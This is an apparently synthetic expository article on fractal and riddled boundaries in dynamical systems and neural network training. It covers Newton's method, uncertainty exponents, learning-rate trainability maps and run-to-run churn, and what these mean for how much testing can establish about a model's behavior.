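# Fractal and chaotic boundaries in neural network behavior, and what they mean for verification

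## Boundaries, fractal dimension and chaos

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights, that turns an input such as an image or text into an output such as a label or a reply. Often only the kind of output matters, such as whether an image classifier answers "cat" or "dog", or whether a language model refuses a dangerous request or complies with it. A boundary separates the inputs that lead to one kind of behavior from those that lead to the other. In some of the cases researchers have measured, both in finished networks and in their training, the boundary between two kinds of behavior is fractal, meaning that it shows new detail at every scale they examined.

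The shape of the boundary between safe and unsafe behavior affects how much a developer can conclude from testing. Suppose a model behaves safely on all ten thousand inputs a developer tries. Almost all possible inputs remain untested, and many differ from a tested one by only a word or a faint change of color. If the boundary is smooth, these close neighbors are nearly always safe too, and finer testing helps at a predictable rate. If the boundary is fractal, the same effort can help much less, and the mathematics for working out how much less is older than modern neural networks.

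A decision region is the set of inputs for which a model gives the same answer or shows the same kind of behavior. A point is on a boundary if every ball around it, however small, contains points with at least two different outcomes.

The theory grew out of the study of dynamical systems, which are processes that apply one rule repeatedly, each time to the previous result. Many of these processes settle into a state or set of states, called an attractor. The starting points that lead to an attractor form its basin of attraction. A basin is the counterpart of a decision region, where the starting point corresponds to the input and the final state to the answer. Aguirre, Viana and Sanjuán (2009), in *Fractal structures in nonlinear dynamics*, define the boundary between basins by the same condition on small neighborhoods.

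### Newton's method and the cube roots of one

Newton's method, a standard recipe for solving equations, gives a good picture of a fractal boundary because the whole rule fits on one line. To solve z³ = 1, start from a guess z and keep replacing it with

z − (z³ − 1) / (3z²).

Here z is a complex number, or a point in a plane, and the equation has three solutions spaced evenly around the circle of radius 1. Each solution has its own color, and every starting point has the color of the solution it reaches.

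For the simpler equation z² = 1, each starting point leads to the nearest solution, so the plane splits into two halves. The cubic equation does not follow this pattern, which would split the plane into three wedges with straight edges. The mathematician Arthur Cayley studied both cases in 1879. According to *Dynamics of Newton maps* (2018), he called the quadratic one "easy and elegant" and saw "considerable difficulty" in the cubic one. Mathematicians found the answer about a century later, when they could use computers.

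Epureanu and Greenside, in *Fractal Basins of Attraction Associated with a Damped Newton's Method*, computed the picture for a grid of 1000 by 1000 starting points in the square from −1 to 1 in each direction. The boundaries between the basins are braids of all three colors instead of straight edges, and magnifying a small piece of braid shows more braid of similar complexity. Every boundary point touches all three basins.

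The formula shows why. It equals 2z/3 + 1/(3z²), and the second term is very large near zero, so a point at distance 0.01 from zero jumps to a distance of more than 3,000. The direction of the jump depends on the direction of the starting point from zero, so one step spreads a tiny disk around zero over the whole far plane. The points then come back toward the center from all sides, a third of the way at each step, and between them reach all three solutions. The tiny disk therefore contains all three colors. Three points, each about 0.79 from the center, land exactly on zero after one step. A small disk around any of them lands on a small disk around zero, so it also contains all three colors. Nine more points land on those three, 27 on those nine, and so on without end. The boundary consists of all these points and the points they accumulate around.

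### Box-counting dimension

The box-counting dimension D measures this kind of intricacy. It describes how N(ε), the number of boxes of side ε needed to cover the boundary, grows as ε shrinks. Halving ε doubles the count for a smooth curve and quadruples it for a filled area. In general, N(ε) grows like ε^(−D), and D is the limit of log N(ε) / log(1/ε) as ε goes to zero, which gives 1 for the curve and 2 for the area. Fractals fall in between. The Koch curve is the outline of a snowflake in which every segment carries a smaller triangle on its middle third. Covering it with boxes one third the size takes four times as many, so D = log 4 / log 3, about 1.26. Benoit Mandelbrot, who coined the word "fractal", gave the coast of Britain a dimension of 1.25.

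Epureanu and Greenside obtained a dimension of about 1.42 for the Newton boundary, using a measure closely related to the box-counting dimension that converges faster in practice. They also tried a damped version of Newton's method, which shortens a step whenever the full step would make too little progress. The single-colored areas grew and the dimension fell to about 1.29, but the boundary stayed fractal.

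### The uncertainty exponent

For a tester, the number of points close to the boundary matters more than the boundary itself. Grebogi, McDonald and colleagues (1983) defined the uncertainty exponent α to measure this. For small ε, the share f(ε) of points whose outcome can change under a perturbation of size ε follows a power law, f(ε) ~ ε^α.

The exponent follows from the dimension. The points at risk are those within about ε of the boundary. Covering the boundary takes about ε^(−D) boxes of side ε, and in a space of n dimensions each box has volume ε^n. The total volume at risk is then about ε^(n − D), and so

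α = n − D.

A smooth boundary has dimension D = n − 1, so α = 1, while a fractal boundary has a larger D and an α between 0 and 1. McDonald, Grebogi and colleagues (1985) classified fractal boundaries and concluded that they should be common in typical dynamical systems, so Newton's method is not an unusual case. The argument has a small gap, because mathematicians have only conjectured that the dimension obtained from f(ε) equals the box-counting dimension in typical systems, though it can never exceed it. *A dynamical meaning of fractal dimension* (Pelikan, 1985) gives rigorous results for some classes of systems.

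One can measure α without drawing the boundary by picking many random pairs of starting points a distance ε apart, counting the pairs that end differently, and repeating this for smaller and smaller ε. Plotted against ε on logarithmic scales, the counts should fall on a line with slope α. In *Basin Adjacency Graphs*, Wagemakers, Srivastava and Sanjuán (2026) did this for Newton's method with separations from 10^(−2) down to 10^(−6.5) and found α = 0.571. This gives D = 2 − 0.571 = 1.429, which agrees well with the older figure.

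The exponent α determines how much the perturbation must shrink to reduce the share of uncertain points. To halve that share, the perturbation must shrink by a factor of 2^(1/α), and to cut the share to a tenth, by a factor of 10^(1/α).

| α | Factor by which ε must shrink to halve f(ε) | Factor to cut f(ε) to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (smooth boundary) | 2 | 10 |
| 0.571 (Newton's method) | 3.4 | 56 |
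| 0.5 | 4 | 100 |
| 0.1 | about 1,000 | 10 billion |
| 0.08 | about 5,800 | about 3 trillion |

Exponents as low as those in the bottom two rows do occur. *Exploring Geometrical Properties of Chaotic Systems* (2024), a study of simple models of nerve cells, uses α = 0.1 as its worked example and reports a boundary with an exponent of about 0.07. The value 0.08 comes from *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (Ly and Gong, 2025), which reports it for the training of a very small neural network. Ordinary double-precision arithmetic carries about sixteen decimal digits. If the power law held down to that scale, going from three digits of precision to sixteen would cut the uncertain share by a factor of ten trillion at a smooth boundary, but by a factor of only about eleven at α = 0.08.

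A low exponent does not necessarily mean a high risk, because the full law, f(ε) = c·ε^α, also depends on the constant c. A plane with a hundred parallel straight borders has α = 1, just like a plane with one, but about a hundred times as many of its points lie close to a border. *Basin entropy* (2016) proposes a separate measure of uncertainty partly because basins with the same exponent can differ in how much boundary they have. At the perturbations a user actually makes, a fractal boundary confined to a remote corner of the input space may matter less than a smooth one that runs through the middle.

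The exponent can also vary from place to place. Grebogi, Kostelich and colleagues (1986) gave two examples of a boundary with fractal and smooth regions intertwined on arbitrarily fine scales. A dimension measured in one window is therefore weak evidence about the next. However, a two-dimensional slice, or even a line, through a high-dimensional space usually gives nearly the same α as the whole space. D is then the boundary's dimension in the slice plus the number of dimensions left out. This is very useful for networks with millions of weights, where only slices can be plotted.

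Fractal dimension is defined in the limit ε → 0, which no computer can reach. *Chaos and Fractals around Black Holes* makes the usual proviso that a numerical dimension holds over a range of scales. For Newton's method, that range was four and a half powers of ten, and a theorem independently guarantees that the detail continues at every smaller scale. No such theorem exists for most neural network boundaries, so "fractal" there means fractal over the scales examined. A straight-line fit over a limited range can even produce a number that isn't a valid dimension. For a driven oscillator, one of the methods Wagemakers and colleagues tried gave an estimate of 2.87, although no set in a plane can have a dimension above 2. They attributed the failure to the method's assumptions about the shapes of the pieces.

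### Riddled basins

Newton's braids have zero area, so a starting point chosen at random has zero probability of lying on them. Every point off the braids lies inside a disk of a single color, though the disk may be tiny. A test result at such a point therefore holds throughout some neighborhood, but it is difficult to find out how large that neighborhood is.

No point in a riddled basin has such a neighborhood. The basin has positive volume, but every ball around any of its points, however small, has a positive share of its volume in another basin, so every point of the basin lies on its boundary. Ly and Gong call boundaries of zero volume "skinny" fractals and riddled basins "fat" ones. Running the process from an exact starting point still gives one definite outcome, but that outcome can't be used to infer the outcomes of nearby points.

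Riddling requires special conditions, usually a symmetry. It can occur when a larger space contains a surface that states never leave once they are on it, and there is another attractor elsewhere. The motion along the surface is chaotic (in the sense defined below) and on average draws in nearby states, but some of the repeating orbits on the surface push states away. Most states that start near the surface settle onto it. But however close to it a state starts, some of its neighbors are pushed away by one of the repelling orbits and end up at the other attractor. Neural networks have symmetries of the right type, because swapping two neurons in a layer along with their connections leaves the network's function unchanged.

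For riddled basins, α is close to zero. *Riddled Basins of Attraction in Systems Exhibiting Extreme Events* (2017) reports a value of about 7.5 × 10^(−7), at which halving the uncertain share would require improving precision by a factor of about 10^(400,000). Aguirre and colleagues write that greater precision brings no improvement for such basins, but because measured exponents are tiny rather than exactly zero, it is safer to say that it brings hardly any. This also means that α alone cannot show whether a basin is riddled, since a riddled basin and a skinny boundary with an exponent of 0.01 would look much the same to any tester with a finite budget.

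### Chaos

Fractals and chaos concern different kinds of predictability, though people often mention them together. In *The End of Classical Determinism*, Sommerer distinguishes quantitative predictability (how well one can forecast the exact state of a system) from qualitative predictability (how well one can forecast which of several outcomes it will reach). The uncertainty exponent is a measure of qualitative predictability. The Lyapunov exponent, which measures quantitative predictability, is the average exponential rate at which two nearby states of a repeated process move apart (positive) or together (negative).

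A simple example is the rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. In *The Many Facets of Chaos*, Sander and Yorke (2015) apply it to two starting values, 1/3 and 0.33. The first alternates between 1/3 and 2/3. The second starts only 1/300 away, but the gap doubles at every step. After seven steps it is 128/300, nearly half the available range. The Lyapunov exponent is ln 2, about 0.69. Chaos is bounded, non-repeating behavior in a deterministic process where small differences grow exponentially. Sander and Yorke say that no single definition covers every use of the word, though they conjecture that the main ones agree for typical systems.

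One of their examples, a pendulum with friction and a periodic push, shows that chaos and fractal boundaries can each occur without the other. At some strengths of the push, every typical start ends in one of several regular, repeating swings (eight, in one case), and the boundaries between their basins are fractal. At another strength, the only attractor is chaotic. Nobody can forecast the pendulum's exact position for long, but it is certain to end up on that attractor, because there is no second basin and so no boundary. At a still stronger push, the pendulum has both chaos and a fractal boundary.

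So fractal boundaries and chaos can each occur without the other, although a system with a fractal boundary and no lasting chaos can still have transient chaos, which is chaotic motion that lasts a finite time. Even when all the attractors are simple, the boundary between their basins can contain a chaotic set, and trajectories that start close to the boundary wander irregularly along it before they settle. In Newton's method, for example, iterates that start near the braided boundaries jump about for a while and then converge quickly to a solution.

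Chaos and fractal boundaries are also hard to predict from the parts of a system. In *Final state sensitivity and fractal basin boundaries from coupled Chialvo neurons*, Lamb and Le (2026) connected two identical model neurons, neither of which is chaotic alone. The pair has a chaotic attractor and a regular one, and the boundary between their basins is fractal.

### Five spaces

To call a neural network's boundary fractal is incomplete until one adds which space the boundary lies in. The measurements come from five.

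- Hyperparameters, the settings that someone chooses before training, such as the learning rate, which scales each correction to the weights. The outcome is whether training converges or diverges, and maps of it can look like pictures of the Mandelbrot set.
- Initial weights, the random values from which training starts. The outcome is which trained network comes out.
- Inputs of one pass through a finished network, for instance all possible images of a given size. The outcome is the network's answer.
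- States of a feedback loop, in which a model's output becomes part of its next input. The outcome is where the loop ends up, if it settles at all.
- The wording of prompts. The outcome is the reply of a language model, or whether it complies or refuses.

A result in one of these spaces does not carry over to another without a further argument. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) describes a language model as three processes, running over layers, training steps and generated words, each with its own state and rule. Training may repeat its update many thousands of times, which allows ample stretching and folding. A single forward pass has only between 6 and about 100 layers, so attractors and Lyapunov exponents, which describe long-run behavior, apply to it only in finite-time versions. The weights are fixed once training ends, and a training run that nearly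 diverged may still produce a network with simple decision regions.

The smallest possible change to a prompt's text is one character, so researchers cannot study ever smaller perturbations as they can with a learning rate, which can change by as little as the computer's arithmetic allows. To look for finer structure, they have to perturb the embeddings instead, which are the vectors of numbers a language model uses to represent tokens (words or parts of words). Most points between these embeddings do not correspond to any text that someone could type.

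## Which training settings converge

Training a neural network means applying one rule over and over, as Newton's method does. The network's weights, written as one long list W, start at random values. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones on the training data, and its gradient g(W) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction and repeats:

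W → W − ηg(W).

Training is very slow if the learning rate η is too small and diverges if η is too large, with each step overshooting by more than the last and the weights growing without limit. The boundary between convergence and divergence matters in practice because training is usually fastest near it.

For a single weight x with loss x², the boundary between learning rates that converge and those that diverge is a single point. The gradient is 2x, so each step with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − 2η. As a result, x approaches the minimum when η is between 0 and 1 and blows up when η is above 1. The boundary is this simple because the multiplier is the same at every step. With most other losses, the multiplier depends on the weight. A slightly different η then moves the weight to a slightly different place, where the gradient may be quite different, and the gap can grow with each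 later step.

The Mandelbrot set comes from a rule of this type. It consists of the complex numbers c for which the map z → z² + c, started at zero, stays bounded, and its border shows new detail at every magnification. Here c corresponds to the learning rate. This resemblance doesn't prove that the border between training settings that converge and those that don't is also fractal. If c is restricted to real numbers, the same map stays bounded exactly when c is between −2 and 1/4, and the border is just those two points. Finding out what happens with a neural network required training one at a great many settings.

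### Maps of a very small network

*The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2024) maps which learning rates make a small network's training converge. The network has 16 inputs, one hidden layer of 16 units and 272 weights. The hidden units apply tanh, an S-shaped function that maps any number into the range −1 to 1. The training data are 272 random inputs with random labels. Each of the two layers of weights has its own learning rate, and the two rates are the axes of the map. Each pixel is a separate training run of 500 steps (sometimes 1,000), with the same initial weights and data. A run counts as convergent if its average loss over the last 20 steps is below its initial loss.

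One image of 4096 × 4096 pixels takes nearly 17 million training runs, one per pixel. Sohl-Dickstein zoomed in on the boundary by doubling the magnification about 50 times, computing a new image each time, for a total magnification of around 10^15. New structure kept appearing until the differences between neighboring pixels were too small for float64, the 16-digit number format he used, and the image turned blocky. He reports structure across more than ten decades (factors of ten) of scale.

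Most claims about measured fractals rest on a much narrower range of scales. In *The Limited Scaling Range of Empirical Fractals*, Avnir, Biham and colleagues surveyed 96 reports of fractals in physics experiments and found that the typical range was between half a decade and two decades. They point out that one decade of the Koch curve is only about two rounds of its construction.

Sohl-Dickstein ran six versions of the experiment. Besides the one above, he tried ReLU units (which replace negative numbers with zero), a network with no nonlinearity, training on random batches of 16 examples, training on a single example, and a map whose axes are the average initial weight and one shared learning rate. The boundary looked fractal in all six. The median box-counting dimension across the images of each zoom ranged from 1.17 to 1.98.

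The result with random batches surprised him, because he had expected their noise to blur the fine structure. He compares it to Lyapunov fractals, which come from a rule that changes at every step. The comparison is close if all runs see the same batches in the same order, because the rule then changes in the same way for every pixel.

Sohl-Dickstein measured these dimensions in regions he chose by hand, and he calls the resulting images "inevitably biased". He also explains why the boundary must stop being fractal when the input layer's learning rate is very small. Only the output layer (the readout) then trains, and training becomes linear regression. Each step multiplies the error by a fixed matrix, as in the x² example, so the boundary is an ordinary threshold. The same map can therefore have both fractal and smooth stretches of boundary, and nobody has measured what share is fractal.

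No experiment with 500 steps can produce an exact fractal. In the tanh network, the loss after 500 steps is a smooth function of the two learning rates, so the line where it crosses the threshold is generally a smooth curve at a fine enough scale. But that scale can be too small for float64 to resolve. If a difference grows tenfold every 20 steps, 500 steps amplify it by a factor of 10^25, and float64 has only about 16 significant digits.

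### Ripples and folds

How much complexity does a loss need before the boundary breaks up? Liu (2024), in *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity*, went back to a single weight and added a cosine ripple of height a and wavelength b to the parabola:

x² + a cos(2πx/b).

Liu ran gradient descent for 1,000 steps at evenly spaced learning rates between 0 and 1.5 and counted the neighboring pairs of rates with different outcomes. The plain parabola has one such pair, however fine the spacing. With a ripple added to the parabola (a = 0.2, b = 0.1), the count grew almost in proportion to the number of rates tested, giving a dimension of 0.996 out of a maximum of 1 on a line. A ripple that grows with the parabola, x²(1 + a cos(2πx/b)), gave a dimension of 0.837.

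The fractal appears when the loss stops being convex, meaning it no longer curves upward everywhere. The curvature of the first rippled loss is 2 − (4π²a/b²) cos(2πx/b), where Liu calls a/b² the roughness. This curvature is positive for every x when the roughness is below 1/(2π²), or about 0.05. The measured dimension was zero below roughly this value and rose sharply above it. The example with dimension 0.996 has a low but very steep ripple, with a roughness of 20, about 400 times the critical value.

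The location of the fractal part of the boundary depends on the type of ripple. The first type can push x only a limited distance in one step, while at any learning rate between 0 and 1 the parabola pulls x inward by a constant factor, so x cannot escape to infinity. The fractal part must therefore lie at rates of 1 and above, where the plain parabola would also fail. The second type has no limit on how far it can push x in one step, and Liu found many boundaries at rates below 1.

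Non-convexity does not always have this effect. In *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, Liang and Montúfar (2025) studied factoring a target number y into a product uv by minimizing (uv − y)²/2. This is equivalent to training a two-layer linear network with one weight per layer, though their theorems also cover longer lists of weights. The loss is not convex, yet they proved that almost every starting point has a single critical learning rate, and they give an exact formula for it. Gradient descent reaches a minimum below that rate and never does above it. Close to the critical rate, it is unpredictable which of the infinitely many minima a run reaches.

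The boundary changed when Liang and Montúfar added weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, here k(u² + v²)/2. They fixed the learning rate and asked which initial weights lead to convergence. They proved that the boundary, once they had removed its symmetries, consists of three smaller copies of itself, and estimated its box-counting dimension at 1.249. The evidence for a non-integer dimension is the numerical estimate and not the proof, because their definition of self-similarity also includes a straight segment, which consists of three smaller segments.

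The number three comes from the update rule. When u and v have the same value x, one step turns it into

(1 + η(y − k))x − ηx³.

A cubic can take the same value at three different points. At large learning rates, one step stretches a region around the boundary and folds it into three layers. Any point that lands on the boundary after a step was already on it before, so three pieces of boundary map onto each piece, three more map onto each of those, and so on. The braids in Newton's method form in much the same way.

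This doesn't happen with smaller steps. For the same problem with weight decay, Liang and Montúfar give an explicit learning rate, depending on the initial weights, below which almost every run converges. At less than half that rate, the run also goes to the nearest minimum.

No comparable theorem exists for the networks people use. For networks built from polynomials, Liang and Montúfar proved that gradient descent is a covering map on the space of weights, excluding a set of zero volume. A covering map can lay several sheets evenly over the same region. The argument needs these sheets to cover a region that contains a boundary, but Liang and Montúfar leave open whether they do.

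In experiments with a more realistic network, a three-layer ReLU network was trained on two classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, at different learning rates η. At moderate rates, the final sharpness (the largest curvature of the loss at the final weights) followed a smooth curve close to 2/η. At higher rates, it jumped between almost all values below 2/η, even for neighboring rates. This is the same kind of sensitivity, but it concerns the final sharpness and not whether the run converges.

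### Fractal or noise in a small transformer

The network in *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (Torkamandi, 2025) is the closest to a language model in this literature. It is a two-layer transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and has 95,973 weights. Torkamandi trained it to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works, using Adam, a widely used version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. One axis of his map is the learning rate of the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, and the other is the learning rate of the rest of the network.

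He also replaced Sohl-Dickstein's convergence rule, which he considered insufficient. His version scales the loss so that it equals 1 at the first step. The average loss over the last 5% of steps must then be below 0.4 and at least 0.1 below the average over the first 5%, and its variance must be below 0.01. He then detected the edges between convergent and non-convergent pixels and applied box counting to them.

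| Part of the map | Resolution | Dimension D | α = 2 − D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main region | 10^(−5) | 1.9772 | 0.023 |
| Main region | 10^(−8) | 1.9715 | 0.029 |
| Main region | 10^(−10) | 1.9649 | 0.035 |
| Main region | 10^(−11) | 1.9783 | 0.022 |
| Upper boundary | 10^(−7) | 1.8118 | 0.188 |
| Upper boundary | 10^(−9) | 1.8218 | 0.178 |
| Lower boundary | 10^(−7) | 1.5810 | 0.419 |
| Lower boundary | 10^(−9) | 1.5413 | 0.459 |

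Torkamandi reads the agreement between magnifications as statistical self-similarity, but noise would produce it too. If a coin toss decided whether each pixel was black or white, nearly every pixel would have a neighbor of the other color. Almost every box would then contain some edge, so halving the box width would quadruple the number of boxes counted, giving a dimension close to 2. Zooming in and tossing the coins again would give the same dimension and the same statistics. Torkamandi also found that the distribution of his convergence score is nearly identical at every magnification, which fits coin tosses equally well.

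The new convergence rule makes noise a serious possibility because a run can fail without diverging. One of the failed runs in the paper continues "To be or not to be" with "ther the the and that", so it had clearly learned something. In parts of the map where the final loss is usually near 0.4, small random-looking fluctuations from the batches could decide a pixel's color, producing speckle at every magnification.

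The lower dimensions, between 1.54 and 1.82, rule out an image in which every pixel is a fair coin toss, but not sparser noise. In *Apparent Fractality Emerging from Models of Random Distributions*, Hamburger, Biham and Avnir worked out what box counting gives for short rods dropped at random on a line. Over one to two decades of box size, the counts look like those of a fractal. The apparent dimension depends on the share p of the line that the rods cover, and for small p it is about √(p/(1 − p)), or 0.2 at 4% coverage. They found similar behavior for disks in a plane. Sparser noise of constant density would therefore give about the same non-integer dimension at each magnification.

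Counting boxes on an image can introduce its own errors. Edge detectors often draw lines more than one pixel wide, and a line counts as a filled area when the boxes are smaller than its width. In *Physical Meanings of Fractal Behaviors of Water in Aqueous and Biological Systems*, a plain line two pixels wide had a dimension of 2.0 at the smallest box sizes and 1.1 at larger ones. Image size can also affect the result. *Fractal Dimension and Vessel Complexity in Patients with Cerebral Arteriovenous Malformations*, a study of blood vessels in the brain, found that a whole image and its halves gave the same value when the side lengths were powers of two, but significantly different values at another size. Torkamandi checked his program on the Sierpinski triangle, a standard fractal, and got the correct value of 1.585. This shows that the program can measure a clean fractal, but doesn't test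 whether it can tell a fractal from noise.

Three checks could separate the two, and the easiest is to run the same settings twice. If a pixel changes color between runs, the computation caused the change, not the learning rate. Torkamandi doesn't report repeating a run, the number of training steps, or the precision of the arithmetic. The precision matters because JAX, the software he used, uses 32-bit numbers by default. Near a learning rate of 0.001, neighboring 32-bit numbers are about 10^(−10) apart, too coarse for a map with a resolution of 10^(−11).

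Another check is to magnify the pictures and look at them directly, not only at their statistics. In his blog post, Sohl-Dickstein describes one zoom, with the average initial weight as an axis, in which what looks like noise repeatedly resolves into structure at a higher resolution. If each outcome were as random as a coin toss, magnification would show only more noise.

One could also count pairs of nearby settings with different outcomes, as in the measurement for Newton's method. With α = 0.023, the share of such pairs should fall by about 27% as the separation shrinks from 10^(−5) to 10^(−11), whereas for coin tosses it should stay the same. The difference is small but measurable with enough runs.

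The evidence for a fractal is much stronger for Sohl-Dickstein's small networks than for the transformer. His zooms cover more decades at a known precision, most of them use no random batches, and his lowest dimensions are far below the value near 2 that dense speckle would give. His highest, 1.98, is more ambiguous. Torkamandi's maps do show that in some regions the outcome at one setting is a poor predictor of the outcome at the next. Whether the boundary there is fractal may not matter much to someone choosing a learning rate.

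A convergence rule can also hide a fractal. Liu found that varying the divergence cutoff from 10^12 to 10^20 made no difference for the first type of ripple. For the second type, a cutoff between 1,000 and a million hid the fractal when the ripple was small, because the run counted as divergent before x reached the non-convex part of the loss.

### Choosing a learning rate

Networks often train fastest at sensitive settings. In Sohl-Dickstein's maps, convergence is typically fastest right beside the boundary. Similarly, in *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026), a network reached 90% accuracy in the fewest passes through its data at learning rates where nearly all runs had a positive local Lyapunov exponent, meaning that small differences in the weights were growing.

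Even so, the edge looks orderly at the resolution people usually search. *A Refresh Interval Does Not Fully Specify a Refresh Schedule* (2026) reports that the lowest unstable learning rate was 0.0368 for a language model with 124 million weights, 0.0286 for one with 350 million and 0.0245 for one with 929 million. This steady decline is useful to anyone who has to guess the rate for a larger model. But the numbers come from coarse grids, and defining the edge as the lowest unstable rate reduces it to a single number. On a finer grid, training might fail at some lower rates or succeed at some higher ones.

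Hyperparameter search also seems to work predictably. In *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, Lourie and He (2025) tried random search on language model pretraining, fine-tuning and image classification. They describe the loss as a complex function of the hyperparameters overall but a simple one near the best settings. This simple region determined the search results after only one or two random tries.

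These findings are compatible with a fractal boundary if the intricate fringe is narrow. A search that moves in steps of 20% will rarely land in a fringe 0.1% wide, whatever its dimension. Liu says of his own results that very narrow fractal boundaries pose little practical risk. The width of the fringe in real training runs is not known. If it is narrow, lowering the learning rate a little restores most of the predictability and slows training only slightly.

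The fractal is a more serious obstacle for meta-learning methods that tune hyperparameters by gradient descent. These methods use the slope of the final loss with respect to each hyperparameter, and within the fringe that slope can be enormous and can switch sign over tiny distances. Researchers already knew that such problems were chaotic and hard to optimize, and Sohl-Dickstein suggests that the fractal boundary is the reason. Meta-learning can't easily avoid the boundary, because searching for the fastest training leads toward it. Random search has less trouble because it compares results without using the slope.

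None of these maps shows how a finished model behaves. Developers normally discard runs that diverge, and the color of a convergent pixel records only that the loss fell far enough. The networks trained at two neighboring convergent pixels could give the same answer to every input, or different answers to many inputs.

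## Which model a training run produces

Two training runs that both converge can still produce models that give different answers. Usually the runs differ in their random seed, the number a program uses to generate its random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the training examples. But a much smaller difference is enough. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 twice. The runs differed only in one initial weight, by the smallest amount that 32-bit arithmetic allows (a typical change would be from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313). After three passes through the training data, one network was right on 41% of the test images and the other on 31%.

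Both networks ended with an accuracy of about 90%. Over repeated experiments, one-bit changes produced roughly as much variation among the final networks as new seeds did. Two networks from different seeds disagreed on 10.7% of the test images. Ly and Gong propose that this happens because the basins of attraction in the space of initial weights are riddled, meaning that a different outcome lies arbitrarily close to every starting point.

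### Riddling with four weights

Ly and Gong make their case first for a network with two hidden units. Each unit has an incoming weight a and an outgoing weight b, and for an input x the output is

½ b₁ tanh(√2 a₁x) + ½ b₂ tanh(√2 a₂x).

Ly and Gong trained a model on eight random data points by plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 2.7. They checked each of a set of conditions that, according to dynamical systems theory, are together sufficient for riddling.

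The surface that training cannot leave comes from the symmetry between the two units. If they start with identical weights, they receive identical gradients and stay identical. The states with a₁ = a₂ and b₁ = b₂ form a plane in the four-dimensional space of weights. A similar plane exists where one unit's weights are the negatives of the other's, because flipping the signs of both weights of a tanh unit leaves its contribution unchanged. Most random starts end up near one of these two planes, and at large learning rates some diverge to infinity. These outcomes also provide the competing attractor that riddling requires.

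Inside the first plane, training at this learning rate never settles. The weights move around a chaotic attractor with Lyapunov exponents of 0.1192 and −0.1039, so a small difference along the most sensitive direction grows by about 13% per step.

The exponents for pushes out of the plane are −0.0190 and −0.1811. Both are negative, so the plane attracts nearby states on average, but the weaker pull closes the gap between the two units by only about 2% per step. Over shorter periods, the plane can also repel nearby states. Ly and Gong cut a long run into windows and computed the weaker exponent for each. It was positive in 28.9% of 32-step windows, 9.8% of 128-step windows and 0.7% of 512-step windows. They infer that the attractor contains repeating orbits that push states away from the plane.

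A point on such an orbit is the tip of a thin wedge of starting weights. Training that starts inside the wedge goes to the other plane or to infinity. Because training within the plane is chaotic, other points in the plane land on the orbit after some number of steps, much as three points land exactly on zero in Newton's method, and each of them is the tip of another wedge. The tips come arbitrarily close to every point of the attractor, so the basin is full of holes.

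In a map of about four million sets of starting weights, the outcomes remain interleaved after repeated magnification. To measure the uncertainty exponent α, Ly and Gong trained 10,000 pairs of nearby starts at each separation for 1,000 steps. They found α = 0.08003 ± 0.00007, so knowing the starting weights more precisely helps very little in predicting the outcome.

The argument for riddling in this network is strong, though partly numerical. The planes follow exactly from the symmetry, but the evidence for chaos and weak attraction comes from computed exponents, and nobody has located the repelling orbits individually. The result also depends on the learning rate. Ly and Gong found no riddling at a rate of 0.1 and a mixture of riddled and solid regions at 1. At 3, the chaotic motion was temporary, and starting points whose motion was still chaotic were interspersed with ones that diverged.

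### Larger networks

The same analysis is infeasible for a deep network, because finding the stability of an attractor in thousands of dimensions takes too much computation. Ly and Gong therefore trained about 500,000 networks of various designs and looked for symptoms of riddling instead. Their main example is VGG-12, a 12-layer image classifier that they cut down to 12,036 weights. They trained it to recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, with half of the training labels deliberately wrong. The wrong labels make the task harder and speed up an effect they needed for the measurement, in which the weights of some neurons shrink to almost zero. The networks still averaged about 97.6% accuracy on the test images.

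The outcome of a run was the set of neurons that had vanished after 30 passes through the data. A grid of 255 by 255 starting points led to 1,772 different sets. Ly and Gong then picked a starting point in a mixed region, drew 1,000 random starting points around it at each scale, and measured the share of pairs that ended differently. That share stayed flat as the scale varied over ten orders of magnitude, giving an exponent of 0.000 ± 0.002. Even among starting points that differed from the original only in the last bit of one weight, 47.7% of pairs ended with different sets of vanished neurons.

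These runs used a fixed order of training examples, but graphics processors (GPUs) can add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. Accumulated random error might therefore have caused the result. Ly and Gong ruled this out by repeating the measurement on ordinary processors (CPUs), where the same start always gives the same network, and obtaining the same exponent. Rounding on CPUs still shifts the weights slightly at every step, but in a repeatable way.

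Riddling would produce an exponent of zero over ten orders of magnitude, but other mechanisms could too. If training amplifies a difference of one part in ten billion to full size before determining which neurons vanish, then every perturbation in the tested range amounts to drawing a new outcome at random. The boundaries could still be ordinary below the smallest scale the arithmetic can represent.

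The flat line can't continue forever, because f(ε) must eventually go to zero as ε shrinks. By Lebesgue's density theorem, almost every point of a basin with positive volume has small neighborhoods that the basin fills almost completely, even if the basin is riddled. Ly and Gong present riddled basins as an exception to this behavior. That claim is too strong mathematically, though it makes little practical difference if the computer runs out of numerical precision before f(ε) starts to fall.

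For deep networks they make a weaker claim, that the results are "consistent with" riddling. *Basin Geometry and Reliable Recall of Dynamical Memories in Reservoir Computing* (2026) studies a different space, the internal states of networks that feed their own state back to themselves. It reports near-zero exponents there and calls the basins "riddled-like", without claiming that they meet the strict definition.

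### Different weights and different answers

Different weights don't necessarily mean different behavior, since two networks that have lost different neurons might still compute nearly the same function. Ly and Gong therefore introduced a functional uncertainty exponent. They start from the churn, the share of inputs to which two trained networks give different answers, and ask how the average churn m(ε) depends on the distance ε between the two starts:

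m(ε) ~ ε^(α_f).

As with α, a value of α_f near zero means that starting closer hardly helps. But α_f directly measures how reproducible the answers are, not the shape of the basins.

For VGG-12, α_f was 0.00 ± 0.01 and the churn leveled off at about 2.9%. With correct labels, the churn was 3.5% and α_f was 0.02 ± 0.01. Ly and Gong also fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The churn averaged 27%, and α_f was −0.001 ± 0.004 over ten orders of magnitude.

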